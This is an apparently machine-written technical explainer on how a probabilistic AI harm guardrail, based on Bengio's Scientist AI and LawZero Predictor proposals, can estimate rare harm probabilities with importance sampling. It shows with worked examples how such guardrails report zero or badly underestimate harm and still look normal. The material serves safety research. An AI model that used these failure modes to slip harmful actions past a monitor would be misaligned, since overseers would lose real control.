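# Estimating the Probability of Harm from Deliberately Skewed Samples of Hypotheses

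## What a harm guardrail estimates and why it samples dangerous hypotheses on purpose

An AI guardrail checks each action an AI system proposes, such as running a command on a server or answering a question, and allows or refuses it before it is carried out. A crude guardrail might look for forbidden words. A probabilistic harm guardrail uses many hypotheses about the situation and estimates how likely the action is to cause harm under each one. It then averages these probabilities, weighted by how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis, and refuses the action if the average exceeds a fixed limit.

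That average is hard to compute because the hypotheses under which an action ends in disaster may hold so small a share of the total support that a computer drawing hypotheses at random never finds one. The remedy is to sample dangerous hypotheses more often on purpose, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Statisticians have used this technique, called importance sampling, for decades and know a good deal about how it can fail.

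### From many hypotheses to one number

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a hospital's servers proposes to delete a directory that appears to hold old log files. The evidence so far fits the possibility that the directory holds only expired logs. It fits slightly less well with the possibility that some of the logs are still in use but have copies elsewhere. It also doesn't quite rule out that the directory is a link to the live patient database, so that deleting it would wipe the records. Each of these possibilities is a hypothesis, written θ, which is a candidate description of how the world works that is definite enough to give a probability that the action causes harm. That probability is the harm score, h(θ). Here the two log-file hypotheses have a harm score of 0 and the database hypothesis has a harm score of 1. A hypothesis in which the link exists but a backup restores the records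 nine times in ten would have a harm score of 0.1.

Bayes' rule determines how much weight each hypothesis should get. A hypothesis has a prior probability, which is its plausibility before any data, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. Their product is the unnormalised posterior, γ(θ). These products rank the hypotheses but do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z = Σ γ(θ), gives the posterior, π(θ) = γ(θ)/Z, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The distinction between γ and π matters because a computer can often calculate γ for any single hypothesis, whereas Z is a sum over all hypotheses, including those nobody has thought of yet.

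The harm probability, p, is the average of the harm scores over the posterior:

p = Σ π(θ) h(θ)

The guardrail refuses the action when its estimate of p exceeds the refusal threshold. If two hypotheses explain the data equally well, and one predicts certain harm while the other predicts none, p is 0.5. A system that chose a single best explanation would estimate 0 or 1, depending on which hypothesis it chose, and would allow the action if its estimate was 0.

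Very small values of p arise naturally in this scheme. Bayesian accounts of scientific inference commonly use a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write a hypothesis down, so simpler hypotheses have higher priors. Ten extra bits cut the prior by a factor of 1,024, and twenty by a little over a million. If a harmful hypothesis explains the data as well as its harmless rival but takes twenty more bits to state, it has about a millionth of the rival's posterior probability.

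### The Scientist AI proposal

The guardrail in this form comes from a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued against the industry's drive towards autonomous AI agents and proposed a "Scientist AI" instead. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses the weighted theories to estimate probabilities for particular questions. The system is meant to be non-agentic, answering questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could help human scientists and also serve as a guardrail for less trustworthy AI systems. As a guardrail, the world model generates the plausible readings of a safety rule, and the inference machine estimates the probability that another AI's proposed output breaks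 the rule. The system rejects the output if that estimate is above a threshold.

The 2025 paper is not entirely consistent about what the machine should estimate. One passage describes the probability of harm averaged over interpretations, which is p as defined above, while another describes the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation, which is at least as large as p. The second wording is closer to a different rule, under which the guardrail judges an output by the worst plausible hypothesis.

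The 2025 paper deliberately omits equations. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is co-president and scientific director, published the formal version in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that is trained towards the Bayesian posterior and never rewarded for the consequences of its answers. The guardrail is the same Predictor applied to questions about harm. Designers specify a harmful event, such as the loss of patient records. For each answer the system might release, the Predictor estimates the probability of the event if the answer is released and if the system stays silent. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more.

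Because the rule uses log-odds, it needs estimates of very small probabilities that are accurate in proportion to their size; being close to zero is not enough. A rise in the probability of harm from one in ten million to one in a million adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, as does a rise from 1% to roughly 9%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the log-odds infinite, so Bengio and colleagues clip all probabilities at a small minimum. If a sampler misses the harmful hypotheses both with and without the release, the two clipped values are equal, so the difference in log-odds is zero and the rule allows the answer at any positive threshold.

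The 2026 paper's main theorem does not cover a guardrail that reports zero because it drew too few samples. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors line up across many queries so as to bring about the harmful event. It does not bound harm from honest mistakes, which come from too little data or computation, and drawing too few samples is a mistake of this kind. The paper calls for α to be conservative enough to allow for estimation error, but it gives no formula for how conservative and leaves an explicit estimator of the guardrail's error to future work. Better sampling would also not change the fact that the guarantee is relative to the posterior. If the data give no hint that the directory is a link, an exact calculation of p will be low and the deletion will still destroy the records.

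The 2026 paper sets out requirements and proofs but describes no working system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied its release, called it a formal case resting on assumptions and proposed experiments to test them. The closest thing to a trial is a set of simulations in a 2024 paper that Bengio wrote with six co-authors and summarised in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The simulations agreed with the theory in toy settings small enough to do the Bayesian calculation exactly. Bengio listed the efficient search for cautious hypotheses, and the effect of approximation error on the bound, among the problems still open. Researchers have trained neural networks to sample hypotheses from a posterior, but Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that they had done so only for short theories in particular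 domains. On this evidence, a harm guardrail that averages over a rich posterior is still a design, and any implementation would have to work out how to estimate p when harm is rare.

### Why ordinary sampling reports zero

Summing π(θ)h(θ) over every hypothesis is infeasible, so the obvious approach is ordinary Monte Carlo estimation, which draws a manageable number of hypotheses from the posterior and averages their harm scores. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value, and its variance is the variance of a single draw's harm score divided by the number of draws (Elvira and Martino, 2021, *Advances in Importance Sampling*).

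Now let p be 0.000001, one in a million, and suppose that harmful hypotheses have a harm score of 1 and all others a score of 0. If the guardrail draws 1,000 hypotheses, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.999999 raised to the power 1,000, or about 0.999. So in 99.9% of runs the guardrail draws no harmful hypothesis and estimates the probability of harm as exactly zero. In the remaining 0.1% it almost always draws just one and estimates 1/1,000, which is a thousand times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all runs, but the guardrail decides from a single run, whose estimate is almost never close to the true value.

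With 1,000 draws, the standard deviation of the estimate is the square root of p(1 − p)/1,000, about 0.000032, or some 32 times p itself. Reducing it to a tenth of p would take about 100 million draws for every action the agent proposes.

Estimating a one-in-a-million probability of harm is probably not worth the trouble for a single action with modest consequences, but a guardrail checks many actions. An agent that took a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. If the harm is severe, the refusal threshold has to be low, and the guardrail must be able to distinguish a probability of 0.000001 from one of 0.0001. It cannot do this with 1,000 ordinary draws, because even at 0.0001 about nine runs in ten would give an estimate of zero.

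The Predictor in LawZero's paper has the same problem in its slower, more deliberate mode. An auxiliary model called the Explainer proposes a few relevant statements of unknown truth. The Predictor draws truth values for them according to its own probabilities, and the system averages the answers over several rounds. In the hospital case, the Explainer may well propose the right statement, that the directory is a link to the patient database. But if the Predictor gives that statement a probability of one in a million, it will draw "false" almost every time, and the average will come out as though the danger did not exist. Bengio and colleagues include no reweighting in their account of this procedure, and the procedure needs none while the truth values come from the Predictor's own probabilities. Reweighting becomes necessary once the system makes the dangerous case turn up more often than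 its probability warrants.

### Searching for harm and undoing the skew

A harm-seeking proposal, q, is a sampling distribution that deliberately oversamples dangerous hypotheses. Someone might obtain one by instructing a language model to think of ways the action could go badly, or by training a sampler to favour hypotheses with high harm scores. Dangerous hypotheses that would take a million ordinary draws to find then turn up often.

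The fraction of sampled hypotheses that are harmful does not, by itself, indicate how likely harm is. Suppose that half of the hypotheses drawn from q are harmful. That fraction reflects how the search was set up. For a different action, where harmful hypotheses hold 10% of the posterior, the same search might well return harmful hypotheses half the time again, even though the probability of harm is 100,000 times greater than for the first action. A guardrail that compared this fraction with its refusal threshold would refuse nearly everything, because its search is designed to find harmful hypotheses.

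The importance weight removes the effect of the search. For each hypothesis it draws, the guardrail computes w(θ) = γ(θ)/q(θ), the unnormalised posterior divided by the proposal's probability of drawing that hypothesis. The weight is tiny for hypotheses that q draws far more often than the posterior warrants and large for those it undersamples. When Z is known, the guardrail can use the normalised weight π(θ)/q(θ), whose average under q is 1. The table applies this to the hospital example, with Z = 0.02 and rounded figures.

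| Hypothesis | Harm score h | Prior × likelihood γ | Posterior π | Proposal q | Weight γ/q | Normalised weight π/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired logs only | 0 | 0.014 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.056 | 2.8 |
| Logs in use, copies elsewhere | 0 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 1.2 |
| Link to patient database | 1 | 0.00000002 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.00000004 | 0.000002 |

The proposal draws the database hypothesis half the time, which is 500,000 times its posterior share, so its normalised weight is 0.000002. In a run of 1,000 draws it appears about 500 times. Each appearance adds the weight times a harm score of 1, and the harmless draws add nothing, so the total is about 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.000001, which is p. The number of appearances varies by about 16 between runs, so the estimate is typically off by around 3%. With 1,000 ordinary draws from the posterior, the typical error was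 about 3,200%.

The example is a favorable case for the method because it has only three hypotheses, the proposal reaches the harmful one easily, and q is a known number for each. Elvira and Martino write that the method requires, at minimum, that q be greater than zero wherever the posterior times the quantity being averaged is not zero. For the guardrail, this means the search must be able to produce every hypothesis that adds to the harm probability. If it could never produce the database hypothesis, no weight could correct for the omission, and the estimate would be zero after any number of draws.

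Physicists faced the same problem long before AI guardrails. Elvira and Martino trace the first use of importance sampling to 1950, when researchers wanted the probability that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield. A good shield stops nearly every particle, so a simulation that follows particles one at a time under the true odds spends almost all its effort on those that never get through, much as the guardrail spends its 1,000 draws on harmless logs. The researchers instead simulated particles under altered odds that favour penetration and weighted each result by the ratio of the true odds to the altered ones. Their task was easier in one respect, because the laws governing a particle's path supply true probabilities that are already normalised. A guardrail can compute γ for the hypotheses its search finds, but it seldom knows Z, so its weights are correct only up to a common factor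 that it must also estimate.

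## Turning skewed samples back into a probability

A harm search gives a guardrail a list of hypotheses, each with a harm score and a weight that corrects for how often the search draws it. Two standard formulas combine these into an estimate of p. The formula that works better when harm is rare requires Z, which a guardrail seldom has.

### Two estimators

Plain importance sampling starts with n hypotheses drawn from the proposal q. For each one the guardrail computes the normalised weight, written r(θ) = π(θ)/q(θ) from here on, and multiplies it by the harm score. The estimate is the average of the n products:

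p̂ = (1/n) Σ r(θᵢ) h(θᵢ)

This estimate is unbiased for any q that gives every harmful hypothesis a nonzero probability. The expected value of r·h under q is Σ q(θ) · [π(θ)/q(θ)] · h(θ), and q cancels to leave Σ π(θ)h(θ), which is p. The variance depends on how much r·h differs from one hypothesis to the next. If q is proportional to π·h, every product equals p and a single draw gives the right answer. Nobody can build that proposal, because its normalising constant is p, the number the guardrail is meant to estimate. Elvira and Martino use it as a guide instead, since the variance gets smaller as q gets closer to the shape of π·h. A harm search is an attempt to bring q closer to that shape.

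Self-normalised importance sampling (SNIS) uses the same draws but the weight w(θ) = γ(θ)/q(θ), which a guardrail can compute without Z. It adds up the weights multiplied by their harm scores, then divides by the sum of the weights alone:

p̂ = Σ w(θᵢ) h(θᵢ) / Σ w(θᵢ)

Each w is Z times the corresponding r, so the unknown factor Z appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Elvira and Martino derive the same formula by estimating Z. The average of γ/q under q is Σ γ(θ), which is Z, so the average weight in a run is an unbiased estimate of Z. Replacing Z with this estimate in the plain formula gives SNIS.

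In the hospital example, a run of 1,000 draws that matches the proposal exactly has 250 draws of the expired logs, 250 of the logs with copies and 500 of the database link. The weights add up to 250 × 0.056 + 250 × 0.024 + 500 × 0.00000004, or 20.00002. Only the database link has a harm score of 1, and its draws contribute 0.00002 to that total. Dividing 0.00002 by 20.00002 gives about one in a million, the correct probability. Dividing 20.00002 by the 1,000 draws gives about 0.02, which is Z, but the guardrail doesn't need Z to calculate the probability of harm.

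Other users of importance sampling can often choose between the two formulas. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) estimates the probability that an engineered system fails. In one of its examples, the uncertain inputs are two independent standard normal variables. Their joint density integrates to 1, so the weights are already normalised and plain importance sampling is available. A guardrail knows its posterior only up to the constant Z, so it has to use SNIS unless it can estimate Z separately.

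### When the search finds only harm

Without Z, the harm probability is a ratio of two sums:

p = Σ γ(θ)h(θ) / Σ γ(θ)

Only harmful hypotheses contribute to the numerator. When harm is rare, almost all of the denominator comes from harmless ones. In the hospital case, the database link supplies a millionth of it. SNIS estimates both from the same draws, so a proposal that favors harmful hypotheses improves the estimate of the numerator but worsens that of the denominator.

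In the extreme case, harm is yes-or-no and q draws only harmful hypotheses, so every sampled h equals 1. The numerator and denominator of SNIS are then the same sum, so the estimate is 1 whether p is one half or one in a million, and more draws do not change it. Plain importance sampling still works with this proposal because q only has to reach the hypotheses that add to p. SNIS requires q to reach every hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability. If q covers only some of them, the SNIS estimate converges to the average harm score among those it covers.

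A proposal that rarely draws harmless hypotheses is nearly as bad as one that never does. Suppose q draws a harmless hypothesis once in 1,000 times and p is 0.000001. A run of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of including no harmless hypothesis, and the estimate is then 1. If the run includes exactly one, its normalised weight is about 1,000, the denominator is about right, and the estimate is about 0.000001. So the same guardrail with the same evidence would estimate that harm is certain in more than a third of its runs and negligible in the rest.

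Graded harm scores reduce this problem only slightly. If q is proportional to γ·h, the ideal proposal for plain importance sampling, each weight γ/q is a constant divided by h. Every product w·h then equals that constant, and SNIS reduces to n / Σ (1/hᵢ), the harmonic mean of the sampled scores. Three draws with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give about 0.23. If hypotheses with harm scores above zero hold a hundred-thousandth of the posterior and p is one in a million, the harmonic mean converges to 0.1. This is the average harm score of those hypotheses and does not account for how improbable they are.

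Giving every hypothesis a small positive score removes the inconsistency in principle. But the harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest entries, which this proposal draws least often. Suppose one hypothesis in a million is certain to cause harm, and the rest look harmless, with a harm score of 0.00000001 each. The proposal then draws a harmless-looking hypothesis about once in 100 times, so 100 draws have a 37% chance of missing them all and giving an estimate of 1.

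### Which way the estimate errs

Most harm searches fall somewhere between these extremes and ordinary sampling, and there the error of SNIS has a usable formula. Let A be the average of r·h over a run and B the average of r. Over many runs A averages p and B averages 1, and the SNIS estimate is A/B. Its error is

A/B − p = (A − pB)/B

The top of this fraction averages zero, so any bias comes from the top and bottom varying together. For B near 1, 1/B is roughly 1 − (B − 1), which makes the average error about −E[(A − pB)(B − 1)]. Since the draws are independent, that equals −1/n times the average of r²(h − p) under q. One of the two factors of r converts the average under q into an average under the posterior, and the result is

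bias ≈ −(1/n) Σ π(θ) r(θ) (h(θ) − p) = −(1/n) × Cov(r, h)

where the covariance is over the posterior. Textbooks have long quoted this expression, but Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, found self-contained proofs hard to come by. A derivation from 1988 obtained it as the first term of a series expansion, which does not establish that the bias is even finite. They prove that n times the bias converges to exactly this quantity, provided the weights are not too extreme in either direction.

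The sign of the bias depends on which hypotheses have large weights. A search that over-samples harmful hypotheses, as intended, gives them small weights and harmless ones large weights. The covariance is then negative and the bias positive, so SNIS overstates the harm probability on average. If the search under-samples harmful hypotheses, they get the large weights, the covariance is positive, and SNIS understates the harm probability on average. Ordinary sampling from the posterior gives every hypothesis a weight of 1, so there is no bias.

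A search can over-sample harm as a whole and still underestimate its probability. For example, two harmful hypotheses might each have half a millionth of the posterior, while the search draws the first half the time and the second once in a billion draws. The second then has a normalised weight of 500, which outweighs everything else in the covariance and makes it positive. A run of 1,000 draws almost never contains the second hypothesis, so the estimate is usually about half of p. A guardrail's estimate is therefore not guaranteed to be too high just because most of its samples were harmful.

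With a sensible proposal the bias is small. If half the draws are harmful and q otherwise follows the posterior's proportions, harmless hypotheses have a normalised weight of about 2 and the bias is about 2p/n. At 1,000 draws that is 0.2% of p, against a random error of about 6%. As Deligiannidis and colleagues point out, the squared bias becomes negligible beside the variance as n grows, which may be why it has received little attention. It matters more when another calculation averages many SNIS estimates, because averaging reduces the random errors but not a shared bias. They analyse an average whose terms are themselves estimated averages. If each term has a bias of order 1/n and the computation is divided in the best way, cutting the typical error tenfold takes 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for unbiased terms. A developer who estimated an agent's average harm probability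 over a range of situations, using SNIS in each one, would face this problem.

The formula also holds only for large n, and how large n must be depends on q. For the proposal that draws a harmless hypothesis once in 1,000 times, the formula gives a bias of about p at 1,000 draws, and so an average estimate of two in a million. The true average is about 0.37, because more than a third of the runs contain no harmless draws and give an estimate of 1. The approximation requires many harmless draws in the run, however many harmful ones there are.

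### The best single proposal for SNIS

The large-sample variance of SNIS, which Deligiannidis and colleagues state for a general proposal, becomes in this notation

variance ≈ (1/n) Σ π(θ)² (h(θ) − p)² / q(θ)

A guardrail's designer can choose q to minimise this variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of terms a²/q, where the q's add up to 1, is smallest when q is proportional to a. Here a is π·|h − p|, so the best proposal for SNIS is proportional to π(θ)|h(θ) − p|. It favours hypotheses whose harm scores are far above or below the average. By contrast, the ideal proposal for plain importance sampling is proportional to π·h, which gives no weight to harmless hypotheses.

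For yes-or-no harm, the best SNIS proposal draws harmful and harmless hypotheses equally often, whatever p is. It weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability times the distance of its harm value (1 or 0) from the average, p. Harmful hypotheses have total posterior probability p and lie 1 − p from the average, so their total weight is p(1 − p). Harmless ones have total posterior probability 1 − p and lie p from the average, so their total weight is the same. The standard error is then 2p(1 − p)/√n, or about 2/√n as a fraction of p when p is small.

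SNIS therefore needs 400 draws for an error of 10%, while ordinary sampling needs 100 million at p = 0.000001. The number of draws SNIS needs does not depend on p, as long as the search can find harmful hypotheses in the right proportions.

The share of harmful draws affects the two estimators differently. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of p, for p = 0.000001 and 1,000 draws, when q follows the posterior's proportions within each group, harmful and harmless.

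| Share of draws that are harmful | Plain importance sampling | SNIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (ordinary sampling) | 3,200% | 3,200% |
| 1% | 31% | 32% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 32% |

Plain importance sampling keeps getting more accurate as the harmful share of the draws, s, rises. Self-normalized importance sampling (SNIS) improves only until half the draws are harmful, then gets worse at the same rate because there are too few harmless draws. For rare harm, the SNIS error is 1/(1 − s) times the plain error, or twice as large when s is 50% and ten times as large when s is 90%.

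Missing the ideal share raises the error of SNIS only modestly, to at most about 1.7 times its minimum for any share between 10% and 90%. The ideal share is one half for every p, so the designer doesn't need to know p in advance. One way to get close to it is to take half the draws from an ordinary sampler that roughly follows the posterior and half from the harm search, with q as the average of the two distributions. This mixture also puts an upper limit on the weights.

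Keeping the right proportions within each group is much harder. In the hospital example, the proposal splits its harmless draws evenly while the posterior splits them 70 to 30, which raises the error only from 6.3% to 6.6%. The error can grow far more when there are thousands of hypotheses and the search finds some harmful ones much more often than others.

### A measured comparison on rare events

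One experiment gives some idea of how much greater. In *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration*, Piatti, Iannucci and Cass (2026) fit neural stochastic differential equations, generative models that produce random paths through time, to known averages such as option prices. As a side test, they estimated the probability that a path from a small synthetic system ends above a threshold, using thresholds exceeded by about one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 paths.

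For each threshold, the researchers trained a controller that shifts a path's starting point and random noise towards the event. The ratio of a path's original probability to its altered one has an exact formula here, so the weights were already normalised and they could apply both estimators to the same samples. They repeated each estimate 100 times on each of seven separately trained models, with 1,024 paths per estimate, and used 800,000 ordinary paths as the reference. The errors below are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of the true probability.

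| Event probability | Ordinary sampling | Plain importance sampling | SNIS | Ordinary runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32% | 16% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 105% | 39% | 79% | 34% |
| 0.0001 | 339% | 79% | 188% | 90% |

Self-normalized importance sampling (SNIS) had 1.8 to 2.4 times the error of plain importance sampling, and the gap widened as the event became rarer. For the rarest event, at four times the budget, SNIS was no better than ordinary sampling (181% error against 165%), while plain importance sampling had an error of 82%.

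Piatti and colleagues trace the gap to the sum of weights that SNIS divides by. Shifting the starting point gives large weights to some paths that miss the event. These paths score zero, so they add nothing to the plain estimate, but their weights still count in the sum. The average weight should be 1, but in their samples it was between 0.75 and 0.97, and dividing by 0.75 inflates an estimate by a third.

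The shifted paths hit the event 15% to 26% of the time, which should be often enough for accurate estimates, going by the previous table. If the weights had been equal among the hits and equal among the misses, a 15% share at 1,024 draws would have given errors of about 7% for plain importance sampling and 9% for SNIS. The measured errors at the rarest event were 79% and 188%, more than ten times as large. The figure of 400 draws for 10% accuracy therefore describes an ideal case, which a trained proposal did not come close to on a small synthetic problem.

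The experiment covers one synthetic system and seven models, and the results varied a good deal between models, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. The direction agrees with the theory, but the results don't show that SNIS is worse in general. If the harm score were the same for every hypothesis, SNIS would be exact after one draw and plain importance sampling would not. Piatti and colleagues themselves use SNIS when training their models, partly because they can rescale all the weights by a common factor to prevent numerical overflow without changing the estimate. Similarly, *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in its climate simulations. It averages unnormalised products to estimate the probability of a heatwave and uses a self-normalised ratio only to describe what such heatwaves look like.

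### Separate proposals for the two sums

If one proposal cannot estimate both sums well, the guardrail can use two. It draws n₁ hypotheses from a harm-seeking proposal q₁ and averages γh/q₁ to estimate the numerator. It draws another n₂ from a proposal q₂ close to the posterior and averages γ/q₂ to estimate Z. The estimate of p is the first average divided by the second. Its relative variance is roughly V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the relative variances of a single term in each average. Both variances can in principle fall to zero, so the floor of 2/√n no longer applies.

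In the hospital example, q₁ can be a search that always draws the database link. One draw gives γh/q₁ = 0.00000002, which is the whole numerator. For Z, q₂ can draw the two log-file hypotheses with equal probability. The two possible weights are 0.028 and 0.012, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so 16 draws reduce the error to 10%. The two estimates take 17 draws in total, compared with about 430 for SNIS with the proposal in the earlier table. Because q₂ never draws the database link, it underestimates Z by one part in a million on average.

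This approach is called target-aware Bayesian inference (TABI), where the "target" is the quantity to average. *Expectation Programming* (2021) builds it into probabilistic programming systems, in which a user writes a statistical model as a program and the computer works out the posterior. Such systems normally approximate the posterior first, without taking into account what the user wants to average over it. The paper describes how to reuse existing inference methods in a target-aware scheme. One of its examples uses annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from an easy distribution to a hard one and estimates the normalising constant along the way.

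The split has an added advantage when a guardrail checks many actions against the same evidence. Z depends on the prior and the evidence but not on the proposed action, which affects only the harm scores. A guardrail that checks fifty actions therefore needs only one estimate of Z and can put a lot of computation into it. Each action then needs only its own harm search and the plain formula. An error in Z affects every action, so if the estimate is 20% too low, all fifty harm probabilities come out 25% too high. The estimate also needs refreshing whenever new evidence changes the likelihoods.

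Dividing by an estimated Z also biases the estimate of p, but the direction of the bias no longer depends on the harm search. The average of 1/Ẑ over many runs is at least 1/Z, so if the two sums use independent draws, the estimate of p is too high on average. Unlike an SNIS estimate, it can also exceed 1. A method from Deligiannidis and colleagues can remove the bias. It runs pairs of coupled random chains until the two chains in each pair meet, then uses the result to construct an unbiased estimate of the inverse of a normalising constant. Multiplying this by an independent, unbiased estimate of the numerator gives an unbiased estimate of p.

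The log-odds rule in LawZero's 2026 paper, which compares releasing an answer with staying silent, depends less on the normalizing constant Z than a fixed refusal threshold does. Z cancels in the odds of harm, Σγh / Σγ(1 − h). When both probabilities of harm are small and the same posterior applies in both cases, the rise in log-odds is very nearly the logarithm of Σγh for releasing the answer divided by Σγh for staying silent. A single harm search can supply both sums. Z is needed only where the rule raises very small probabilities to a minimum, because the guardrail must check whether a probability is below that minimum.

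### Reducing the bias with recycled samples

A guardrail limited to one proposal can still reduce the bias of SNIS without drawing new samples. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) rearranges the existing draws into a sequence of pools. Each pool contains the current hypothesis and N − 1 unused draws from q. The method computes the weights, then chooses the next current hypothesis from the pool with probability proportional to weight. Earlier algorithms kept only the chosen hypotheses, but BR-SNIS computes an SNIS estimate on every pool, drops the early pools and averages the remaining estimates.

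The bias shrinks because the sequence favours pools with a higher average weight, B. In the long run, the probability of a pool is proportional to B times its probability under N independent draws from q. The SNIS estimate on a pool is A/B, so the extra factor of B cancels the denominator, and the long-run average of the estimate is the average of A over independent draws, which is p. In the harm search, a pool with no harmless hypothesis has a tiny total weight and an estimate of 1. Such pools push ordinary SNIS upwards, but the sequence almost stops producing them because a harmless hypothesis, once found, tends to stay in the pool.

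Cardoso and colleagues prove that the bias falls exponentially with the number of pools. With the half-and-half proposal, the bound they quote on the bias of ordinary SNIS works out to 24/n. At 600 draws that is 0.04, which is too large to be useful when p is one in a million. Six pools of 100 hypotheses use about as many draws, and the bound for the last pool is about 0.0000000045, less than half a percent of p.

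The improvement is smaller than it looks because the bound of 0.04 is very loose here. By the large-sample formula, the actual bias of SNIS is about 0.3% of p. The random error is much larger, and recycling does not reduce it and can even increase it, because discarding early pools leaves fewer samples in the average. To compensate, Cardoso and colleagues suggest reshuffling the draws several times and averaging the results. The method is most useful when many estimates feed into one average, or when harmless draws are scarce.

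The proof assumes that the weights have a finite maximum, and the bias bound shrinks more slowly when that maximum is larger. With pools of 100, the bound shrinks by a factor of 34 with each pool if the largest normalised weight is 2, but by only about 9% if it is 500, like the weight of the neglected harmful hypothesis described earlier. For a closely related algorithm, Deligiannidis and colleagues allow unbounded weights as long as some power of them above the first has a finite average, but the guaranteed decline is then polynomial, which is much slower.

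When harmless draws are scarce, even an unbiased method can also give a wrong estimate in nearly every run. Suppose BR-SNIS uses pools of 1,000 with the earlier proposal, which draws a harmless hypothesis once in 1,000 times. Once the sequence has found a harmless hypothesis, the typical pool contains that one and about one more, and the estimates average around 0.63p. The missing 0.37p comes from roughly one pool in 2.7 million, in which the current hypothesis is harmful, no harmless one is drawn and the estimate is 1. The long-run average is exactly p, but nearly every guardrail that used the method would report a figure about a third too low.

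## Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

An estimator can be right on average but wrong in almost every run, as the recycled samples of BR-SNIS were. In plain importance sampling, if the search reaches some harmful hypotheses much more easily than others, most runs give an estimate below p. A few give one far above it, which brings the average up to p.

### One search with 100 draws

Suppose that harm is yes-or-no and that the hypotheses about the hospital directory fall into three groups. Most are benign. A few involve the link to the patient database, the most obvious danger. The rest involve a nightly billing job that fails without the directory and then corrupts the drug-dosage records. The search almost never proposes the billing-job hypotheses, even though the evidence supports them nine times as strongly as the database ones.

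| Group | Harm score | Posterior | Proposal | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Harmful, easy to find | 1 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.002 |
| Harmful, hard to find | 1 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 9 |

The true harm probability p is 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01. In a run of 100 draws, about 50 are benign and add nothing. About 50 come from the easy group and add 0.002 each, for a total of 0.1, or 0.001 after dividing by 100. Each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from the hard group, so the chance that a run misses that group entirely is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Runs that miss it estimate p at about 0.001, a tenth of its true value.

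In 9% of runs the search finds exactly one hypothesis from the hard group. Its weight of 9 adds 0.09, so the estimate is about 0.09, nine times the true value. In the remaining half a per cent it finds two or more, and the estimate is 0.18 or higher. Because the estimate is unbiased, its average over all runs is 0.01, but no single run of 100 draws gives a figure near 0.01.

SNIS behaves almost identically, giving estimates of about 0.001 in the runs that miss the hard group and 0.08 in those that find one member. Its formal bias, calculated from the covariance formula, is only about −6% of p. Removing this bias completely would raise the average by about 6% of p but still leave nine runs in ten about 90% too low.

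The runs that miss the hard group also look normal. Half the sample is harmful, the largest weight is about 2, and the effective sample size, a common check on the weights, is about 50 out of 100. Repeating the run helps little, because there is a 74% chance that three independent runs will all give about 0.001.

### How many draws are enough

The error is easier to analyse after dividing the estimate by p. For each hypothesis let

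ℓ(θ) = π(θ)h(θ) / (p q(θ))

which is the normalised weight times the harm score, divided by p. The plain estimate divided by p is then the average of ℓ over the draws. The expression π(θ)h(θ)/p is itself a probability distribution. For yes-or-no harm it is the posterior restricted to harmful hypotheses and rescaled to add up to 1, or the harm-conditional posterior. So ℓ compares how much of the harm a hypothesis accounts for with how often the search draws it. In the example ℓ is 0.1/0.499, or 0.2, for the easy group and 0.9/0.001, or 900, for the hard one.

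Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that the number of draws needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the average of log ℓ over the harm-conditional posterior. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the harm-conditional posterior from the proposal, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is zero when the two match. Their theorem has two halves. With n = exp(D + t) draws, the average relative error is at most

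e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ℓ > D + t/2)

and with n = exp(D − t) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches even (1 − δ)p is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log ℓ ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Both probabilities are over the harm-conditional posterior. If the values of log ℓ cluster closely around D, as they often do in large systems, both bounds shrink towards zero as t grows. The estimate is then accurate with many more than exp(D) draws and almost certainly too low with far fewer.

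The second half has a short proof. Under the proposal, ℓ averages 1, so a single draw has ℓ above a cut-off a with probability at most 1/a, and a run of n draws contains at least one such draw with probability at most n/a. If a is 10n, at least 90% of runs contain none, and their estimates come entirely from the harmful hypotheses below the cut-off. On average, those hypotheses contribute only p times their share of the harm. In the example, hypotheses with ℓ below 900 account for a tenth of the harm, and a run of 100 draws usually gives a tenth of p.

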